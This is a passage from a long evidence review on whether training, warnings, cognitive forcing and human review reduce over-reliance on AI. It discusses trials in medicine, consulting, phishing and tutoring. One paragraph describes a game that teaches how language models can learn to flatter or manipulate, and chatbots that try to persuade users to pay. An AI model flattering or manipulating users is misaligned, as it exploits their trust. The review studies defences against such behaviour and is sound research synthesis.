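Practice with feedback probably works better than information alone. A student can learn from a text that chatbots make mistakes, but not which of the next eight answers is wrong. If she commits to a prediction about each answer and then sees the result, she can learn which signs go with bad answers and how often she misses them. She also practises responding, for example by asking what information the chatbot needed. But this works only if the feedback is prompt and correct, and in ordinary use of AI it is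 often neither. Someone who follows slightly wrong advice about a tax form may not find out for two years, if ever.

The contrast between the Estonian text and the French workshop is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. The workshop was also about 35 times longer, its students were younger, and the tests measured different things. To isolate the effect of practice, a trial would have to give one group two hours of lectures and another two hours of exercises. Medical educators have begun to combine lectures with exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked with a chatbot.

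### Learning what not to ask, and whom not to pay

People can also use AI more safely by deciding when not to consult it. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested lessons on this decision with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university degree. Six members of the public helped design the materials. The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch an animation, look at a set of images or receive neither, then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various health questions.

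For riskier questions, such as whether symptoms require a doctor, the average was 3.12 without a lesson, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, it was about 3.9 in every group. People who had a lesson had become more selective, since general distrust would have lowered the average for safer questions too. They also scored higher on a short quiz about ChatGPT.

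But the study measured knowledge and intentions, not behaviour. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions, and that in everyday life the animation would have to compete with everything else online for attention. The lesson had also just told people which kinds of question were risky, so their answers partly show that they remembered it. Its list of risky questions reflects what ChatGPT could do by May 2024. Avoiding the chatbot might make a person safer if she uses a search engine or asks a pharmacist instead, but not if she ignores the symptom.

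Persuasion is another setting where an AI's advice may not serve the user's interests. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between replies to earn a reward, and so see how a model can learn to flatter or manipulate. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the game or to a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no good reason or steered people towards a featured hotel.

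Players of the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. A 42% reduction in odds is a smaller reduction in probability, so if half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The result only just reached statistical significance. The study measured behaviour, but in a simulation where participants knew they would not lose real money.

The game has the same weakness as the course in suspicion, because it made people less likely to be persuaded by the charity as well as by the apparent swindler. Fan and colleagues accept that it may build a general resistance to persuasion. Players may have shown some discernment in the amounts they promised. Among people who agreed to pay, players promised more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the swindler ($43 against $61). But the game also affected who agreed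 to pay, which weakens these comparisons.

### Two trials in which every doctor was trained

Two trials led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, are often cited in arguments about teaching people to use AI. All the participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of teaching on language models, including how to evaluate their output.

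In the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors worked through up to six written cases. The researchers randomly chose which doctors could use GPT-4o in addition to conventional resources, and experts graded the doctors' reasoning.

| | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained doctors | 71.4% | 42.6% |
| Untrained doctors | Not tested | Not tested |

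After statistical adjustment, giving trained doctors a language model made a difference of 27.5 percentage points. To find the effect of training, the researchers would also have needed to test untrained doctors (the bottom row) and compare them with trained doctors who had the same access to the model. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, the entry in the AEA RCT Registry, correctly describes the question as whether access to ChatGPT helps doctors who have already had the training.

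The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, offered ChatGPT's recommendations to all 44 participants. For a random half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Doctors could ignore the recommendations, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% consulted them. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Since the flawed advice had errors in only half of the cases, the drop in score on those cases may have been about twice as large.

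So 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. We can't tell from the trial whether the training helped, because we don't know how many points untrained doctors would have lost. The course was very effective if they would have lost 30, but useless for this purpose if they would have lost the same 14.

Some accounts treat these trials as evidence that training works, though all the participants had been trained. The announcement of a talk by Qazi, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, credits the 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention". It also describes the comparison group in the second trial as "unassisted", though those doctors had ChatGPT's advice too. An article by his university, LUMS, concludes from the first trial that training in critical evaluation is essential. That may well be true, but the trial assumed it from the start. *Mitigating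 Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a further trial, with 72 doctors, which tests a nudge and again includes only people with AI training.

In the first trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, which suggests that even after training they relied on it too little. They may have rejected correct suggestions or failed to ask for them. But LUMS reports that doctors beat the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and context that the model missed. Doctors who always followed the model would have done worse in those cases.

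### Lessons that may raise confidence

In a 2023 experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an introduction to writing effective prompts. On a set of tasks that suited GPT-4, both groups with AI did much better than the group without it, and the trained group did slightly better than the untrained one.

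The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. It required consultants to combine a company's figures with details from interviews. About 84% of those working alone reached the right recommendation, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the training. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the task is out of date. But the lesson about course content may still apply, since a course on getting more out of an AI tool doesn't necessarily teach people when to doubt it, and may encourage them to rely on it more.

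In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People who rated their technical knowledge of AI highly were more confident and less accurate in judging how well they had done.

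This correlation doesn't show that courses cause overconfidence, and other correlations point the other way. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) of clinicians choosing antidepressants. Clinicians with no familiarity with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended as those who were extremely familiar with machine learning. Real expertise may protect people in a way that merely believing they have it does not.

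Asking people how AI-literate they feel is a poor way to predict how they will behave. In the French study, students' answers about their use of AI had almost no correlation with their scores. The role-playing game raised both self-rated AI literacy and resistance to persuasion, but people who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade. An employer that meets its duty under the EU's AI Act with a course and a satisfaction survey will therefore learn very little about whether its staff now catch more errors.

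### Does it help to pay people for being right?

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi tested whether people already know enough and just don't make the effort. They asked participants about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and provided a model that usually got such questions wrong.

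The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and said they didn't know on 44%. With AI available, they answered 9% correctly and said they didn't know on 3%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for accuracy raised correct answers to 16% and "don't know" answers to 8%.

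In another experiment in the series, the researchers displayed the AI's advice automatically instead of letting people request it. The advice lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by about 13 when money was. Having money at stake made no detectable difference to how much the advice reduced "I don't know" answers.

So lack of effort explains part of the problem, and a lesson that leaves incentives unchanged may be working against those incentives. But most of the damage remained even when people had a reason to be careful. They may have had no way to check the AI's answers, since thinking harder doesn't help someone who can't remember the colour of a shirt. The experiment also used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so people would have done best by distrusting every answer. It therefore shows how badly people can do when they mistake a poor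 adviser for a good one, but not how often they would reject a good one.

### What happened when a hospital trained its staff

Employees have other work to do, so they may not read training material the way volunteers in an experiment do. The best workplace evidence comes from a related problem, phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into clicking on a harmful link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023.

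The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups and sent them a fake phishing email each month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or tailored to that email. In the fifth, people who clicked saw only an error message.

The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. Averaged over the ten emails, it was 13.8% without training and 12.0% with it. The rate varied far more between emails, from under 2% of recipients for a message about an Outlook password to about 31% for one about holiday policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once. The trial measured behaviour in real working conditions, as few studies of AI training do, but the emails were fake, so the clicks caused no harm.

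More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. People in the interactive groups who finished a session were later 19% less likely to click a suspicious link than those who didn't, while finishing a static page brought no such benefit. Practice may work better than reading, but staff chose for themselves whether to finish, and conscientious people may both complete training and avoid suspicious links. Ho and colleagues point out that this would not explain why completing a static page made no difference, and they leave the question open.

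They also describe a study by Lain and colleagues in which people who received training did no better than people who got an email warning that failing the next test would have consequences. If that result holds, much of the small benefit of training may come from reminding people that the threat exists.

Several features of the hospital trial probably carry over to AI. Checking an AI's output is also secondary to employees' main work, accepting the output is easier than checking it, and staff will give online courses the same ten seconds of attention. An employer that sends everyone a link to an AI module should expect an effect closer to the hospital's than to the French school's.

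Other features do not carry over. The hospital trained people only after they clicked, so most staff received no lesson in any given month, and the 1.7 points describe the effect of the whole programme rather than of a completed lesson. Phishing attackers also keep designing more convincing emails, whereas a chatbot's unintended errors don't adapt to the training. And an employee loses little by deleting a doubtful email, but may lose correct work by rejecting doubtful AI output. The trial counted clicks on fake emails but not the genuine emails that staff ignored, so it can't show whether staff judged emails better or just became more distrustful. The equivalent count for AI, of correct output that people reject, would matter more.

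### How long a lesson lasts, and how far it reaches

The French students took their test two days after the workshop. In the studies of reading, health questions and persuasion, participants took the test in the same session as the lesson. Research on computer security suggests that these tests came too soon to show whether the gains last. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four to five months, and one in which they lasted only a month.

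Their own data on how long the effect of training lasts are ambiguous. Every employee at UC San Diego Health must also take a security course each year, and those who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had completed it more than a year before. Ho and colleagues infer that the course offers little protection, since a useful course should help most when it is fresh. But a course with a lasting effect would produce the same result. The quiz studies make that explanation less likely, but it can't be ruled out without a group that never took the course.

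People may also struggle to apply their training in new situations, because the AI changes as well as the task. Students in the French workshop practised on subjects other than science and still applied what they had learned, which is modest evidence that the training transfers. But they used similar chatbots on both days, so it is unknown whether their new habits would carry over to a different model. The main trials also tested people who receive advice and then decide. An employee who supervises an AI agent often sees only finished work or an action the agent has already taken, and it is uncertain whether a habit of asking follow-up questions would help her.

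An employer could run a much better trial by randomly assigning staff to no course, a lecture, or practice with feedback. Six months later, it would test them on a model they had not trained with and count both the wrong answers they accepted and the right ones they rejected. The trial would need just under 400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40% if each person made one decision, and fewer if each made several. Many companies put more people than that through AI courses every year, so they would only need to leave some staff untrained for six months and then test everyone.

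## Do warnings, prompts and human review catch AI errors?

An employer that gets little from training courses can change the work itself by putting a warning beside the AI's answer, making staff commit to their own answer first, or having a second person approve the output. These measures reach everyone who does the task, including people who skipped the training, but their effects vary widely. General reminders that AI makes mistakes do little, though flagging a particular answer as doubtful did better in a recent randomised trial. Human review can add more errors than it removes.

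### Doubting, checking and relying

In a June 2026 review of the research, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things a user may do with an AI's answer. Scepticism is recognising that the answer may need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect the decision. A clerk with a long queue may doubt an answer but use it anyway. She may check it against a page that contains the same mistake, or reject it without checking, which helps only if the answer was wrong.

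Nearly all experiments measure reliance, but only six of the 18 studies in the review's main table examine verification, and only two examine scepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers rarely know whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked badly. Each problem would need a different remedy.

General warnings are among the easiest measures to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed results in the review. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false claims it had generated. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims still influenced them about as much.

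A likely reason is that a notice beside every answer does not help readers tell which answers are wrong. A clerk who took it seriously would have to check everything, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. Blanchard and colleagues point out that organisations may also undermine their own disclaimers by advertising the same tool as reliable.

Bo and colleagues tested three stronger interventions on 400 people who were given AI advice on logic and estimation problems: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but, as with the course in suspicion described in the previous section, people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. Some became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

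### Pointing to the doubtful answer

More specific information looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found that describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch more errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence for such cues limited. Someone also has to find the pattern of failures first, and may have to do so again when the developer releases a new model.

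Users who watch an AI fail adjust their reliance on it, but not by much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw failures on simple diagrams and those who saw them on complex ones. Participants had to write their own prompts, so the bids also reflect how well they thought they could write them.

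The best test of a targeted cue is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi. In Qazi's earlier trial, flawed advice lowered trained doctors' scores by 14 points. In the 2026 trial, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

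A random half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, which the researchers derived by averaging the output of three language models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be anything from slight to large.

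This nudge is partly a technical intervention, because it gave the doctors a second opinion from three other models in a form they could take in at a glance. It also depends on those models not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes. They may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted in a sound recommendation, but still get a case wrong when ChatGPT does so on its own. They would then show a green light for a wrong answer, which could be worse than showing no light. A trial using errors that ChatGPT made on its own would show how often this happens.

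### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts users so that they think before they see or accept AI advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the AI's suggestions, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

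Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two exercises for people reviewing a newer kind of output, the plan that an AI tool shows before it carries out a request. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

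The group that examined assumptions had the lowest rate of over-reliance, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that approach. But its rate was significantly lower only than that of the "what if" group, and did not differ significantly from that of people who had no exercise. When the researchers analysed overall accuracy, adjusting for individual differences and the task, the odds of judging the output correctly were less than half as high for people who examined assumptions as for people who had no exercise.

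Dropout may also have made the groups differ. The researchers assigned people to the four conditions in turn, yet 60 finished with no exercise and only 45 finished the assumptions exercise. If impatient people were more likely to drop out of the more demanding version, the remaining group would look more careful than the group that started. This experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer the assumptions exercise to no exercise.

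Users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the group given them over-relied on the AI the most. An organisation that chose its prompts by staff survey could have picked the wrong one here, and might have rejected the ones that worked in 2021.

### When a source makes a wrong answer convincing

Citations should help people catch AI errors because they make answers easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete.

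Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a danger in citations too. They built CORA, a system that searches medical references and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six doctors who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

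How they used the advice depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the doctors did not reliably notice when this happened. When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

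The study can't show that the citations caused this, because the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations at random. The doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and a doctor already inclined to agree may have read the passage generously. The groups in the bottom row are also very small. Everyone saw citations, so the study doesn't show whether the doctors would have resisted bad advice better without them.

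Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should distinguish a source that proves an answer from one that only covers the same subject. Until it can, a reviewer who opens the source has to consider whether the passage would read the same if the answer were wrong, because such a passage is not evidence for the answer.

### Experience is only partial protection

Organisations often respond to these difficulties by having an expert do the check. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) shows that this has limits. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI that the researchers controlled. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

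| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others did, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Part of the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions may exist because the right ones helped, since the comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done unaided.

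A smaller study found that expertise gave better protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated "unremarkable" fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. The AI's mistakes in those cases were also all of one kind, a marked spot that an expert could look at and dismiss.

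### When does review help?

A reviewer can do harm as well as good, because she may change outputs that were right. Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that she catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. After review, the wrong outputs are the errors she missed plus the correct outputs she spoiled:

final error rate = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

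Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time. The table compares two reviewers who each review 1,000 of its outputs and correct 40% of the errors. They differ only in how often they change a correct output to a wrong one.

| | Spoils 5% of correct outputs | Spoils 2% of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 100 | 100 |
| AI errors left after review | 60 | 60 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 45 | 18 |
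| Total errors after review | 105 | 78 |
| Final error rate | 10.5% | 7.8% |

The first reviewer catches 40 errors but leaves the organisation slightly worse off than it would be with no review.

Review reduces errors only if *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong, is below *ad*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's error rate and *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects. In this example the limit is 4.4%. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer still corrects 40% of its errors, the limit falls to 0.4%, or one correct output in 250. Even the second reviewer would then raise the error rate from 1% to about 2.6%. She could therefore reduce errors with one version of a tool and add them with the next, even if she works the same way.

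Real figures suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether tutors had praised students well. Participants had advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be right 80% of the time. The next table applies the formula to their results when people saw only the AI's verdict, and to the counts from the dermatology study.

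| Reviewers | AI wrong (*a*) | AI errors corrected (*d*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | Wrong after review | Limit for *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors using CORA | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17.4% | 4.8% |
| Trained tutors | 20% | 34% | 21% | 29.7% | 8.5% |
| People without tutor training | 20% | 25% | 13% | 25.8% | 6.1% |

In all three groups, accepting every AI answer would have produced fewer errors. The trained tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes than the others did, but they also overruled it more often when it was right, and finished with a worse score. The tutors' result is debatable because "right" meant agreeing with labels from two senior tutors and a researcher, and good tutors can disagree about praise. The doctors made fewer errors with CORA than when working alone, when they were wrong 29.2% of the time, but they would have made fewer still by accepting all its answers.

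Some errors do far more harm than others, so counting them is not enough to judge whether review helps. The first reviewer would still reduce total harm if the errors she caught were on average over an eighth more harmful than the ones she introduced. A bank clerk who delays 45 ordinary payments but stops 40 fraudulent ones has done well. This is a good reason to use review for decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, such as an arrest or an irreversible transfer.

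An organisation can measure both rates by mixing outputs it knows to be right or wrong into the reviewer's queue. This would supply the evidence Green wants governments to have before they rely on human oversight. The organisation can also limit the damage by letting reviewers send a doubtful output to a colleague instead of changing it themselves. The measure of *d* should count whether reviewers correct an error, not just whether they suspect one, because the Estonian students who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers usually failed to find the right one.

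### Reviewing a better diagnostician

The gap between AI systems and their reviewers is growing in some fields. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presents an October study in Science of MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*) and works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

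The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because a hospital would normally send the hardest cases to specialists. But the gap is still 33 points on the emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's ordinary work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that a simulation does not establish what happens to patients, and that a hospital study is to follow.

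The study compared the AI with doctors, so it does not show how well a doctor would review the AI's diagnoses. On the difficult cases, a doctor who replaced the AI's diagnosis with her own whenever they disagreed would lower accuracy from 83% to 36%. By the formula, if she corrected a fifth of the AI's errors, her review would help only if she changed fewer than about 4% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. She would need to overrule the AI rarely, and to have a better reason than simply disagreeing with it.

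She might have such a reason if she knows something the AI doesn't, for example that the patient has stopped taking a drug still listed on the chart. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, found signs that people still contribute something. They had 101 American generalist physicians write management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician worked on some cases with conventional resources, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked.

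Access to AI raised the physicians' scores, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the recommendations alone, because the physicians and GPT-5.4 had missed different things.

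Wu and colleagues also tested 24 AI systems on such cases and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of them, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a critical test that the AI never suggested. Because a missing test doesn't appear in the plan, a reviewer who checks the plan line by line can overlook it. She is more likely to notice it if she writes her own list first and then combines the two.

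Answering first preserves whatever the person would have contributed, which is a better reason to do it than the hope of making people more suspicious. But the combined score was calculated, and nobody has shown that doctors who follow this procedure would achieve it.

Another AI could also review the output. In the same study, having models check each other's plans reduced potential harm only when a strong model had the final say, and teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models checking their own work. If that holds elsewhere, people may add more by deciding which tasks the AI should do and when to switch it off than by inspecting individual answers. The formula does not measure the value of those decisions.

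### The time it takes to check

Suppose a reviewer has seven hours a day to check 140 outputs, or three minutes for each. If AI lets her colleagues produce ten times as many, she has 18 seconds for each. In both cases the organisation can comply with a rule that requires human review, but in 18 seconds she is unlikely to catch many errors that take thought to spot.

There is little direct evidence on how time pressure affects review, and the experiments above did not compare rushed reviewers with unhurried ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. It is likely that *d* falls too. Review aids also take time. In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, people took six or seven seconds per item when they saw only the AI's verdict and ten to thirteen when they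 also saw explanations or highlighting, with no significant gain in accuracy.

A better approach may be to focus reviewers' time where it is most useful. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and most of those with low scores had one reader instead of two. The reading workload was 44% lower with AI support, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

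Screening with AI support found more cancers, and there was no sign that it also missed more. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common than without AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so the effect of AI support on the harm that matters most is unknown. Even so, the trial is much stronger evidence than the experiments with written cases, because it followed real patients. It also tested a whole way of working, in which radiologists still looked at every woman's images but gave some more attention than others.

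### Do reviewers lose the skill to review?

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. By week four, their accuracy when judging new items alone was 15.3 percentage points lower than in the first session.

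Another result from the study makes it doubtful that this fall reflects lost skill. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and the change was not statistically significant. If they had lost the skill, they should have lacked it then too. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that dependence within the session or fatigue may explain part of the larger fall. The study also had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without AI.

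The study gives better evidence that people learned little from being corrected. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* adds that unaided judgement was associated with the chatbot's style, and was better when it asked guiding questions and worse when it gave the answer away. The researchers did not assign these styles at random, so the difference may arise because a chatbot asks more questions of people who already reason well.

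A colonoscopy study described by Sánchez has more worrying results, though its design is weak. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI detection became routine, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study only compared the periods before and after, so different patients or heavier workloads could account for some of the fall. In randomised trials, AI support during the examination raised detection by 9 to 14 percentage points.

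If both results hold, a clinic with reliable AI would find more adenomas than before, but its doctors would be worse at finding them whenever the system was unavailable or wrong. Doctors could do some examinations without AI to stay in practice, but those patients would go without its help. If doctors practised on recorded examinations with known findings instead, no patient would lose that help, and the clinic could check whether its doctors still caught what the AI missed.

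## Does safety culture reduce harm? Evidence from medicine, aviation and industry

A clinic with a long waiting list may be tempted to cancel the sessions in which its doctors practise without AI. Whether it keeps them depends partly on its safety culture. Most proposals for safe AI use assume that a stronger safety culture reduces harm, and hospitals, airlines and factories have been testing versions of that assumption for decades. Harm fell sharply after several programmes intended to change culture, but most of these also changed procedures, equipment or authority. The few attempts to measure culture separately have produced conflicting results about how much it contributed.

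### One checklist, three results

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are technical, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. Others are about teamwork, such as having everyone give their name and role and having the surgeon describe what could go wrong.

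Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, adopted the checklist. They hypothesised that the checklist "and the associated culture changes it signified" would reduce deaths and complications. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals after the province required them to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, reported a trial in Norway in which five surgical specialties at two hospitals adopted the checklist one after another, in random order.

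| Study | Operations or patients | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 7,688 | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 1.5% before, 0.8% after |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 215,711 | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 5,295 | 19.9% before, 12.4% after | 1.6% before, 1.0% after (not significant) |

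The three teams defined complications differently, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

Results at two of the eight hospitals in the first study point to different explanations for the fall in complications. At one, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, while the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%. Better-timed antibiotics could account for much of that fall without any change in attitudes. At another, staff were already completing all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and that figure didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain this, but so might the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to perform better when they know they are being studied. Without comparison hospitals, Haynes and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

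The Ontario study is much larger, and its result rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the first study, but not a smaller benefit. The odds of death could have fallen by as much as 20% or risen by as much as 3%. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths across the province in three months. Most of the operations were low-risk, so a checklist had less harm to prevent. Six in ten patients went home the same day, and a fifth had eye surgery.

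The Norwegian design is better at separating the checklist's effect from a general improvement in care, because at any moment during the rollout some specialties had the checklist and others did not. But drawing lots among only five specialties could not make the groups alike, and orthopaedic operations rose from 33% of the total before the checklist to 55% after it. The benefit remained after statistical adjustment for this and other differences. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, still criticises the trial for the differences between its groups and for excluding operations without a full checklist from its main result, a fall to 11.5%.

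The table uses the figure for all operations. The gap between the two numbers implies a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations where staff skipped some or all of the checklist after its introduction, which is still well below the 19.9% before. Perhaps the team's new habits carried over into those operations, or perhaps the change in the mix of patients accounted for part of the drop.

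### Is "poor culture" a tested explanation?

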